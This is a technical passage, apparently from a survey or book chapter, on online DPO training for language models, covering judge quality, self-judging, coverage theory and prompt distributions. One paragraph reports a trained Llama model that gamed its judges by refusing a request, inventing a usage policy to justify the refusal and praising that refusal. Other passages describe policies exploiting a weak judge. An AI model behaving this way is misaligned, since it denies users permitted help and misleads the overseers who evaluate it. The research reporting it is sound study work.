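As a control, Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy with the reward model from RLAIF as its judge. This policy beat RLAIF, so the DPO loss did well with the same judge. But in automatic evaluation by Gemini Pro, it won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the judge. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward model's failure to keep up with the changing policy. That is plausible, especially given Singhal and colleagues' measurements, but the reward model may also have been a poorer judge from the beginning, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

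The other control varied the size of the prompted judge. On TL;DR, again according to Gemini Pro, online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 46.7% with the middle-sized PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. All three online policies trained on fresh responses, so freshness alone was not enough to beat old responses with human labels. Human raters saw a smaller gap between offline DPO and online DPO with the XS judge, giving them average scores of 3.46 and 3.41.

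A weak judge did better on the helpfulness task. With PaLM 2-S as the policy and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the judge, online DPO won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO. Using PaLM 2-L as the judge raised this to 89.3%. The judge quality needed evidently depends on the task and on the offline data used for comparison.

### Whether longer answers explain the result

Online DPO produced noticeably longer answers than the other methods, and both people and language models tend to favour longer ones, so some of its advantage might reflect this bias. To check this, Guo and colleagues sorted the TL;DR summaries into groups of similar length and compared the human scores within each group. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at similar lengths.

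This is good evidence that length doesn't explain the whole result on TL;DR. A comparison in which every system had to summarize the same posts at the same length would be stronger, because a policy may write long summaries for some kinds of post and short ones for others. The check covers only TL;DR, so the results on the other two tasks aren't corrected for length.

In another experiment, they deliberately varied length by telling the judge on the helpfulness task to favour answers that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". The average answer shrank from about 120 tokens to 90 and 40, respectively, and the human score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The starting model scored 3.19, so the very short answers lost most of the improvement. The missing words may have contained useful advice, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to lost advice and how much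 to a preference for longer answers.

The same experiment shows that a prompted judge is easy to adjust. A developer who wants shorter answers can edit the judge's instructions, whereas a reward model would need new preference data and retraining.

Two later papers handle the judge's verdicts differently. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that a language model agreed with people more often when it scored answers than when it chose between two. Their method uses the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning, and it outperformed Guo and colleagues' method in their evaluations. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a very small study, dealt with position bias by discarding pairs whose verdict changed when the answers were swapped. Only about 80% of pairs were kept for DPO training.

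### The policy as its own judge

Guo and colleagues' smallest judge was the same size as the policy but remained a separate model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the policy judge itself. They began with Llama 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and scored each out of five, averaging three attempts at scoring. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a DPO pair. (A fixed model wrote the new prompts.)

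Yuan and colleagues argued that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, whereas a policy that judges its own responses might improve at both responding and judging. Their model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round of DPO and 20.44% after a second. Its agreement with human rankings also improved. But it made no progress on mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggested to them that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

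Self-judging can work because recognising a better answer is often easier than writing one. If the judgement adds nothing to the policy's existing inclinations, however, training only strengthens them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference policy. Substituting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

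$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If the current policy gives the panicking user the blunt reply 80% of the time, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ gives it 94% of the time. This increase helps when the most likely answer is the right one. Here it makes the worse reply more common, and the next round would make it more common still.

Gains from self-judging also tend to run out. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they lasted through both rounds of DPO that Yuan and colleagues ran. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a third round on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The decline may have other causes, since the experiment reused the same prompts in every round.

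In D2PO, Singhal and colleagues also tried self-judging, where the policy labels pairs using its own implicit rewards. Training failed to converge on two of the four synthetic tasks and did poorly on a third, but self-judging was the best option on the fourth. They suspect that the policy's noisy labels damaged its ability to judge, which made the next labels worse. A separate reward model, trained only on gold labels, avoided this loop.

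The Meta-Rewarding method is meant to improve the judge as well as the answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the same model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgements, and DPO trains it on comparisons of both answers and judgements. All the feedback still comes from one model, so a mistake it makes in all three roles can go uncorrected.

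### Programs that check answers

Self-judging helped least in mathematics, where the simplest judge works best. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that checks answers, which takes almost no compute to run. The program also can't become outdated as the policy changes, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on which model is solving it.

A program that checks only the final answer accepts a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, and it may reject a correct result in an unexpected format. The program in Singhal and colleagues' arithmetic task was stricter. It compared every line of working with the correct line, which was possible because each problem had only one acceptable solution. No such program could choose between two replies to someone who is anxious about a presentation, so developers still need a person or a model to judge replies to requests like that.

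### Judge quality in recent experiments

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues varied the judge in online DPO with newer models. They trained three policies with about 2 to 3 billion parameters each on a harmlessness task. As a deliberately weak judge, they used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. Policies trained with it often beat their starting models in more than 90% of comparisons, but their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10%. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the judge, one of the policies won only 50 to 60% of comparisons, and benchmark losses were generally smaller.

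The same judge labelled the training pairs and determined these win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit DeBERTa would score highly with it. The harm also varied widely between runs. With DeBERTa, Gemma-2B lost 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average, but the standard deviation was 14 points because some runs collapsed and others did not. It lost almost 10 points with Beaver, a much larger reward model built for safety, so a bigger judge didn't reliably prevent collapse.

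A more capable judge can also be fooled in more elaborate ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO rather than DPO, but the judge has the same role in both. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them, some scoring immediately and others reasoning in writing first. Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately earned more and more reward, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. When the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose along with the reward.

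An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal as appropriate. This fooled both the judge used in training and gpt-oss-120b, even though gpt-oss-120b's instructions included a rule against such manipulation. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark.

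After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed set of responses, yet they produced very different policies. Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed this difference, because a policy in training keeps finding answers that the judge overrates, and a fixed test set contains only answers that nobody optimised against the judge.

Reasoning also makes judging compute-intensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge, for up to 120 hours. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tries to save compute by combining a judge that needs little of it with one that needs more, much as D2PO does. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments and graded them, while the larger Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a limited number. The Haiku grader then received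 Opus's written comments, so each Opus review gave it more information than a single preference label would.

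## Why fresh responses help, and when they do not

Writing new responses and judging them throughout training costs far more than reading pairs from a file. The main argument for paying this cost concerns coverage, or how far the sampled responses include those that the policy being sought would give. A source of responses $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C\qquad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

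In the example of the panicking user, the starting model gives the warm reply 20% of the time and the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ gives it 65% of the time, so $C$ is about 3.2. If the starting model wrote a warm reply only once in 10,000 attempts, covering a policy that wrote one 65% of the time would take a $C$ of 6,500. A thousand pairs from that starting model would probably not contain a single warm reply. (Training data can also lack the right prompts, which is a separate problem.)

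The DPO loss constrains only the responses in its pairs, so offline training can move probability to other responses without affecting the loss. A policy that has shifted in this way will start to generate those responses, and in online training a judge then evaluates them. Each step of this argument holds, with some qualifications.

### What a pair does to other responses

Because DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely without raising its loss, other responses can gain probability.

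A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It states that a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that could never appear in the data. The theorem is right about the direct training signal. Suppose a policy stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities. A DPO step then raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others alone, so the loss does not directly promote a good response that is missing from the data. But the probabilities must add up to one, so the missing response's probability can still change. If the chosen response starts at 19%, the rejected one at 80% and a missing third at 1%, the third has risen to about 1.3% by the time the other two are equally likely. It falls again as the chosen response becomes more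 likely.

The effect can be much larger in a neural network, which uses the same weights for all responses. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that as training goes on, DPO comes to mainly lower the probability of rejected responses. Chosen and rejected responses often share words and patterns, so the chosen response loses probability too, and responses outside the pair gain it. They showed this in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the unseen responses gained probability.

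The problem was mildest when the policy initially gave both responses in a pair a fairly high probability (0.12 rather than 0.02). Yan and colleagues count this as on-policy data, but the pairs stayed fixed. The experiment therefore supports starting with pairs that resemble the policy's own output, but it doesn't test whether refreshing them helps.

Moving probability outside the pairs can also be what a developer wants. If the dataset contains only mediocre replies, the policy should learn what makes one better than another and then write something better than both. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO can do this when a response's reward is a linear function of known features and the data vary enough in those features. It can make the best response more likely even when no response in the dataset becomes more likely. Offline DPO includes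 no check on whether a particular policy has generalised well.

### The three-response example

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reduce the problem to one prompt with three possible responses. The dataset has one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
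| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero when $b=0$, for any positive $a$. The policy can therefore have zero loss with $a=0.1$ and the other 90% of its probability on $y_3$, about which the data contain no information.

PPO can't end there because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability. Any policy that could produce $y_3$ would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, so it can't be optimal for PPO. DPO uses reference probabilities only for the responses in its pairs, so the zero never enters the calculation. Xu and colleagues use the example to complete a proof that every policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises it.

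The example shows a result DPO could reach, but training may not lead there. If the policy kept a separate score for each response, gradient descent from the reference policy would leave $y_3$ at zero and approach the same solution as PPO. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

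Suppose the policy at $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$ now samples its own pairs. Both responses are $y_3$ in 81% of them, both are $y_1$ in 1%, and the remaining 18% contain one of each. Two identical responses have a margin of zero, so DPO learns only from the mixed pairs. If the reference policy gave $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, the implicit reward of $y_3$ would be infinite and the loss unusable. A language model's final layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so a more realistic reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

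With $\beta=0.1$, the policy's implicit rewards now favour $y_3$ over $y_1$ by 0.84 points. Fresh sampling lets the judge compare the two responses. If the judge prefers $y_1$, the update pushes $y_3$ down with a weight of 0.70, compared with 0.5 at the start of ordinary DPO training. The final probabilities depend on the true rewards. If $y_1$ is worth one point more, it ends up about 11 million times as likely as $y_3$. If $y_3$ is worth one point more, it ends up 44 times as likely as $y_1$, as it should.

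But the judge has to rank the responses correctly. A reward model that wrongly gave $y_3$ one point more than $y_1$ would make PPO's optimal policy favour $y_3$ by the same factor of 44. In the original example, the reference policy gave $y_3$ zero probability, so no such mistake could affect PPO's optimal policy. Mixed pairs also become scarce as a policy settles on one response, falling to 2% of pairs when $y_3$ reaches 99% probability. And if $y_3$ is excellent but the policy rarely generates it, online training may miss it.

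### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues find Xu and colleagues' example too easy, because a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward under the Bradley-Terry model. DPO can still fail under their own assumptions, which are that rewards are finite and that DPO's implicit rewards are accurate for the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.

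For example, suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the implicit rewards of both replies to the panicking user are 0.1 points too low. The difference between the rewards is still right, so the DPO loss is as low as it would be for the best policy. The mean squared error of the rewards is only 0.01. But each reply's probability is $e^{-0.1/0.1}=0.37$ times what it should be, and the other 63% of the policy's probability goes to replies that the reference policy never gives. This makes the KL divergence infinite, so the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise falls to minus infinity.

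To prevent this, the data must cover more than the best policy. Song and colleagues take the reference policy as the source of the responses and define two conditions:

- **Global coverage:** the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every possible policy $\pi$.
- **Partial coverage:** the ratio is at most $C_{\text{KL}}$ for every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

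With the convention $0/0=0$, the ratio is zero for a response that neither policy gives. If $\pi$ gives a response that the reference policy never gives, the ratio is infinite. Global coverage must hold for every possible policy, including one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so every response must have a reference probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model technically meets this condition, but a 100-token reply in which each token has a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least about $10^{30}$, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

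Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage for any performance guarantee, while RLHF needs only partial coverage. If $J$ is the value of the shared objective and both methods have the same error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le O\big(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

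The RLHF result also requires the reward model's scores to stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most $2R'/\beta$, but this limit can be loose. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is 20, which would let the trained policy give a response a probability of one half, even if that were roughly $e^{40}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Partial coverage is a weaker requirement than global coverage, but $C_{\text{KL}}$ may still be enormous.

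The theorem doesn't cover online DPO. Song and colleagues analyze a version of RLHF in which a reward model trained on old pairs scores fresh responses. They leave methods that use fresh preference labels, including Guo and colleagues', to future work. In the proof, RLHF's advantage comes from bounded rewards and from applying the KL penalty to responses the policy generates.

Song and colleagues tested the penalty separately with HyPO, which runs DPO on an offline dataset and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled responses. On the TL;DR summarisation task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Fresh responses can evidently help even without labels. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that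 their theory may not explain all the gains from online RLHF.

### How coverage improves from batch to batch

The coverage constants above describe a fixed reference policy. Kim and colleagues study a sampling policy that improves during training. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and measure how much those features vary among a policy's responses. Their coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which the best policy's variance is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's in every direction of feature space. This constant is never larger than the maximum probability ratio and can be far smaller.

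Suppose the only feature is whether a reply is warm. The best policy gives warm replies half the time, but the starting model gives them 1% of the time. Only 2% of the starting model's pairs contain one reply of each kind, compared with 50% of the best policy's, so $C$ is about 25. If training on the first batch raises the share of warm replies to 20%, then 32% of the next batch's pairs will be mixed and $C$ will be about 1.6. On average, a label in the second batch is much more useful than one in the first.

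Kim and colleagues prove that this improvement continues from batch to batch, under several assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, so it makes random errors but no systematic ones.
- The policy adjusts the reference probabilities through a linear function of fixed features, and some policy of this form is optimal.
- The best policy's responses still vary in every feature.
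- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy gets further from the best one.

Let $\epsilon$ be the error allowed in the policy's parameters and $R$ the size of the region in which training searches for them. Offline learning from the starting model's responses needs at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labelled pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,900 on-policy, though the real numbers would depend on constants that the comparison leaves out. The on-policy figure is lower because poor coverage adds to the number of pairs needed mostly at the beginning of training, whereas in offline learning it adds to the number needed for every increase in precision.

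Even with online learning, every batch must contain on the order of $C$ pairs, because the policy must generate some good responses before training can make them more likely. The guarantee also assumes that responses vary, and the batch size it requires grows in inverse proportion to their variance. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy for the panicking user gives the warm reply 99.98% of the time, so its responses hardly vary. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that takes half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to spread over the features. In theory, it needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on $C$.

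### Controlled comparisons

Experiments had supported using fresh responses before these theorems appeared. According to Song and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly found that online methods beat offline ones, tested several explanations and concluded that on-policy sampling was essential. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar and colleagues studied the effects of the data, the loss and the sampling, and favoured combining a contrastive loss, such as DPO's, with on-policy sampling.

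In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, online DPO used fresher responses than offline DPO, but also a different judge. Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the same summarisation task. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two summaries of each post, and one fixed reward model labelled all the pairs. The on-policy version wrote new summaries in each of five rounds, while the off-policy version made five passes over the summaries from the first round. Over five repeated runs, the on-policy version ended with clearly higher win rates and rewards. The off-policy version soon stopped improving and got worse after the first pass. Because the judge and prompts were the same, the new responses are the natural explanation for the difference.

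The advantage was smaller on general chat. Llama 3 8B started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%, and three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 45.4%, so off-policy training achieved about two thirds of the on-policy gain. The off-policy model also scored higher than the on-policy model on three of the six other benchmarks, though by only 0.01 points on one. Its largest lead was 1.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

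### Choosing which fresh responses to compare

Sampling both responses directly from the current policy may not be the fastest way to learn. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse how the choice of pairs affects the number of updates needed. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, a separate score for each response, and exact gradients, as if the judge could supply unlimited labels. They track how far the difference between two responses' implicit rewards is from the difference between their true rewards.

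If the two responses come from a uniform distribution, this gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each update and is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. Shi and colleagues propose mixing in pairs of one response with a high implicit reward and one with a low implicit reward. The sigmoid in the DPO loss is flatter for these pairs, so they produce too small a correction for their error, and sampling them more often makes up for this. With these pairs, the bound becomes $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which is about 0.0000002 after five updates, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

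In this framework, both offline DPO on the reference policy's responses and ordinary on-policy DPO count as uniform sampling, over different sets of likely responses, so fresh responses alone don't bring the faster rate. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they count the labels needed when labels are limited, while Shi and colleagues count the updates needed when labels are unlimited. Fresh responses still help in Shi and colleagues' analysis, because errors matter most for responses that the current policy or the best policy is likely to give.

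For language models, Shi and colleagues approximated the lopsided pairs by combining the token probabilities of the current and reference policies. After three rounds on a safety dataset, offline DPO beat the reference policy on 73.3% of test prompts, on-policy DPO on 78.3% and the mixed sampler on 80.7%. The same reward model labelled the pairs and determined these wins, so the results show how well each method did by that model's scoring. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward model scores aren't enough, and they did not run public benchmarks.

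### When the policy's own responses are too poor

Most of these experiments began with a policy that could already write good responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, tried policies that differed more in ability. They trained each for two rounds and used either its own responses or those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in each round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

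| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses, then own responses | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

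Llama 3 always learned more from its own responses, while Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, always learned more from the dataset and got worse in the first round when trained on its own responses. Zephyr did best when trained first on the dataset and then on its own responses, scoring 14 points higher than after two rounds on its own responses.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A policy first needs varied responses to learn which ones the judge prefers, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, these helped Zephyr much less than the dataset did (13.5% against 20.8%). In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on the dataset, they helped more than the dataset did (29.3% against 23.8%).

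The results fit the theory of coverage quite well. If a weak policy rarely writes a good response, the judge can only choose between bad ones, and a varied dataset written by other models will cover more of what the policy needs to learn. Kim and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the batches are large enough to make up for poor initial coverage. Once training on the dataset has improved the policy, its own responses become worth comparing.

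Sun and colleagues suggest a test for when to switch to training on the policy's own responses. For each prompt, the judge compares two responses from the policy with two from the dataset, and the developer should switch if the judge prefers the policy's more than half the time. The judge preferred Llama 3's responses 62% of the time and Phi-2's 23%. Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after it trained on the dataset. The test failed once, when Zephyr scored 58% after a round of training on its own responses but still gained more from the dataset. In all these experiments the policy wrote its responses in large rounds, so the results don't show how a weak policy would do if it wrote new ones after every update.

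### When only the rejected response is fresh

Pan and colleagues raise a different objection. They study a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the current policy generates only the rejected ones. They prove that this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning, which would make the fresh responses almost irrelevant.

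If $\beta$ is small, the weight in the DPO gradient is close to one half for every pair. The rejected responses are ordinary samples from the policy, and the average gradient of the log-probability over a policy's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. The rejected responses therefore cancel out on average. What remains is the gradient for imitating the chosen responses, and the next term in $\beta$ adds a KL penalty:

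$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model started with a win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. With the UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO raised the win rate to 37.6%, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised it to 35.8%. With a smaller dataset, the two methods reached 19.0% and 18.7%, respectively.

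This result doesn't apply to online DPO in the usual sense, where the policy writes both responses and a judge picks which one to reject, so the rejected responses are no longer ordinary samples. If the policy gives the panicking user the warm reply 20% of the time and the judge always prefers it, the chosen reply is warm in 36% of pairs and the rejected one in only 4%. The gradients from the chosen and rejected replies therefore don't cancel, and the difference trains the policy to write the warm reply more often.

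More generally, Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more than that of the rejected ones. When they kept the worst available responses as the rejected ones and improved the chosen ones, the win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best responses as the chosen ones and varied the rejected ones, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In online DPO, the chosen response can be no better than the best one the policy has just written, which helps explain why Phi-2 learned so little from its own responses.

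Combining the two sources can also help. With good offline data, making 10% of the mixture on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, though the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points. With poor offline data, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Pairs written by other models

In delta learning, a policy learns from the difference in quality between two other models' responses. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on pairs written by a large and a small Qwen 3 model. Such pairs are useful because a policy can learn from responses other than its own.

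Pan and colleagues derive a formula that suggests why they can work. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent samples from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy moves towards responses that the large model writes more often than the small one, and the policy doesn't need to resemble either model. At $\beta=0.1$, if the large model gives a response twice as often as the small one, the policy's probability of giving that response rises by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, relative to a response that both models give equally often. The pairs can therefore train the policy on any difference between the two models' responses.

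The ratio is informative only for responses that at least one of the two models is reasonably likely to write. If training gives the policy a bad habit that neither model has, such as telling every anxious user to cancel their presentation, no pair will contain it. A judge would see the habit once the policy wrote its own pairs.

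## When a mismatch in prompts matters

A judge will see such a habit only if a training prompt brings it out. Fresh sampling does nothing to ensure that one does.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) splits the probability of a labelled comparison into three factors, which separates the prompts from everything else:

$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\mu(x)\;\cdot\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\;\cdot\;p^*(c\mid x,y_1,y_2).$$

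Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy that writes the two responses, and $p^*$ gives the probability of each verdict $c$ from the people whose preferences the model should learn. Online DPO uses the current policy as $\pi$ and a judge to approximate $p^*$, but it still draws its prompts from $\mu$.

Fresh sampling removes response shift, but the prompt distribution $\mu$ can still be wrong, which is easy to overlook. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists "no distribution shift" among the advantages that online DPO shares with PPO, by which he means response shift. A rule that the prompts must match the training distribution would be ambiguous, because training involves several distributions of prompts.

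### Four prompt distributions

Prompts do four different jobs in the making of a model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe their prompts in enough detail to serve as an example:

| Prompts | What they are for | Sun, Zhang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts | Teaching the model to follow instructions, which also shapes the reference policy | 100,000 requests from LMSYS-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations |
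| Judge prompts | Training the judge or checking its accuracy | Irrelevant in the main experiments, where a large reward model's scores count as the truth |
| Generation prompts | Drawing out the responses that the judge compares | 120,000 other requests from LMSYS-1M |
| Target prompts | Using or evaluating the finished model | 1,024 further requests from LMSYS-1M and 805 from AlpacaEval |

In many projects, two of these lists are the same. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* observes that most work takes its generation prompts either from the reward model's training data or from a general pool of requests that users might send. Reusing the reward model's prompts makes the generation prompts match the judge prompts, while using a pool of likely requests makes them match the target prompts if the developer has guessed well. A developer who reports matching the distribution could mean either one.

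"Match" is also ambiguous. It could mean that two lists of prompts cover the same kinds of request, or that they also contain them in the same proportions. A list with 90% requests for explanations and 10% requests for quick facts matches a list with the reverse proportions only in the first sense.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't settle any of this. They studied only response shift, though they note that users' prompts and people's values can shift too. They suggest that a developer could deal with a change in values by rewriting the judge's instructions, but they call the shift in prompts "still a challenge". Their evaluation prompts were of the same kind as their generation prompts, so they have no results for unfamiliar ones. Later studies often hold the prompts constant as well. Oh and colleagues used one prompt pool in all their runs so that only the judge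 and the method of selecting pairs would vary, which leaves the effect of the prompts unknown.

Values can change without any change in prompts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that preferences vary with users' location and demographics. No choice of prompts will resolve that, because two people can send the same request and want different answers.

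### Why the proportions might not matter

There is a good argument that the proportions of prompts make no difference. The objective that DPO and PPO share is an average over prompts, so we can write it as

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,J_x(\pi),$$

where $J_x(\pi)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$ minus the KL penalty there. Suppose the policy can set its answers to each prompt without affecting its answers to any other. The best it can do is then to maximise every $J_x$ separately. Multiplying $J_x$ by $\mu(x)$ makes a prompt count for more or less in the total, but doesn't change which answers are best for it. The same holds for the DPO loss. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the average loss on a prompt is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by as much as the true ones, and this remains so if the prompt appears twice as often.

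Suppose there are two types of prompt. Type A asks for an explanation, and a long answer earns a reward of $+1$. Type B asks for a quick fact, and a long answer earns $-1$ because it makes the fact harder to find. A short answer earns 0 on both. Let $\beta=0.5$, and suppose the reference policy gives long and short answers equally often. If the policy has a separate parameter for each type, the best policy's log-odds of giving a long answer are $1/0.5=2$ on type A and $-2$ on type B, so it gives long answers 88% of the time on type A and 12% on type B. These figures are the same whether type A makes up 90%, 30% or 1% of the generation prompts.

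A developer who accepts this argument has no reason to worry about the proportions of users' requests either. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) proposes training for the least favourable distribution of prompts within a set distance of the original one. If the reward model were fixed and the policy treated every prompt independently, this objective would have the same solution as the ordinary one, because the policy that is best on each prompt is also best on any mixture of them. The method can therefore help only if some part of the argument fails in practice.

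The argument assumes that the policy has separate parameters for each prompt, that the labels reflect the true rewards, and that training includes every prompt users will send. It also describes the final policy that training would reach with unlimited time and labels. Even when the proportions of prompts don't change that policy, they affect how soon and how accurately training reaches it. If 90% of 1,000 prompts are type A, the policy trains on 900 explanation prompts and 100 quick-fact prompts. If the pairs are equally informative, the margin of error for the reward gap is about three times as large on type B.

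### When prompts share parameters

A language model uses one set of weights for every prompt. Mandal and colleagues represent this in their theory with a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\theta^\top\psi(x,y)\big),$$

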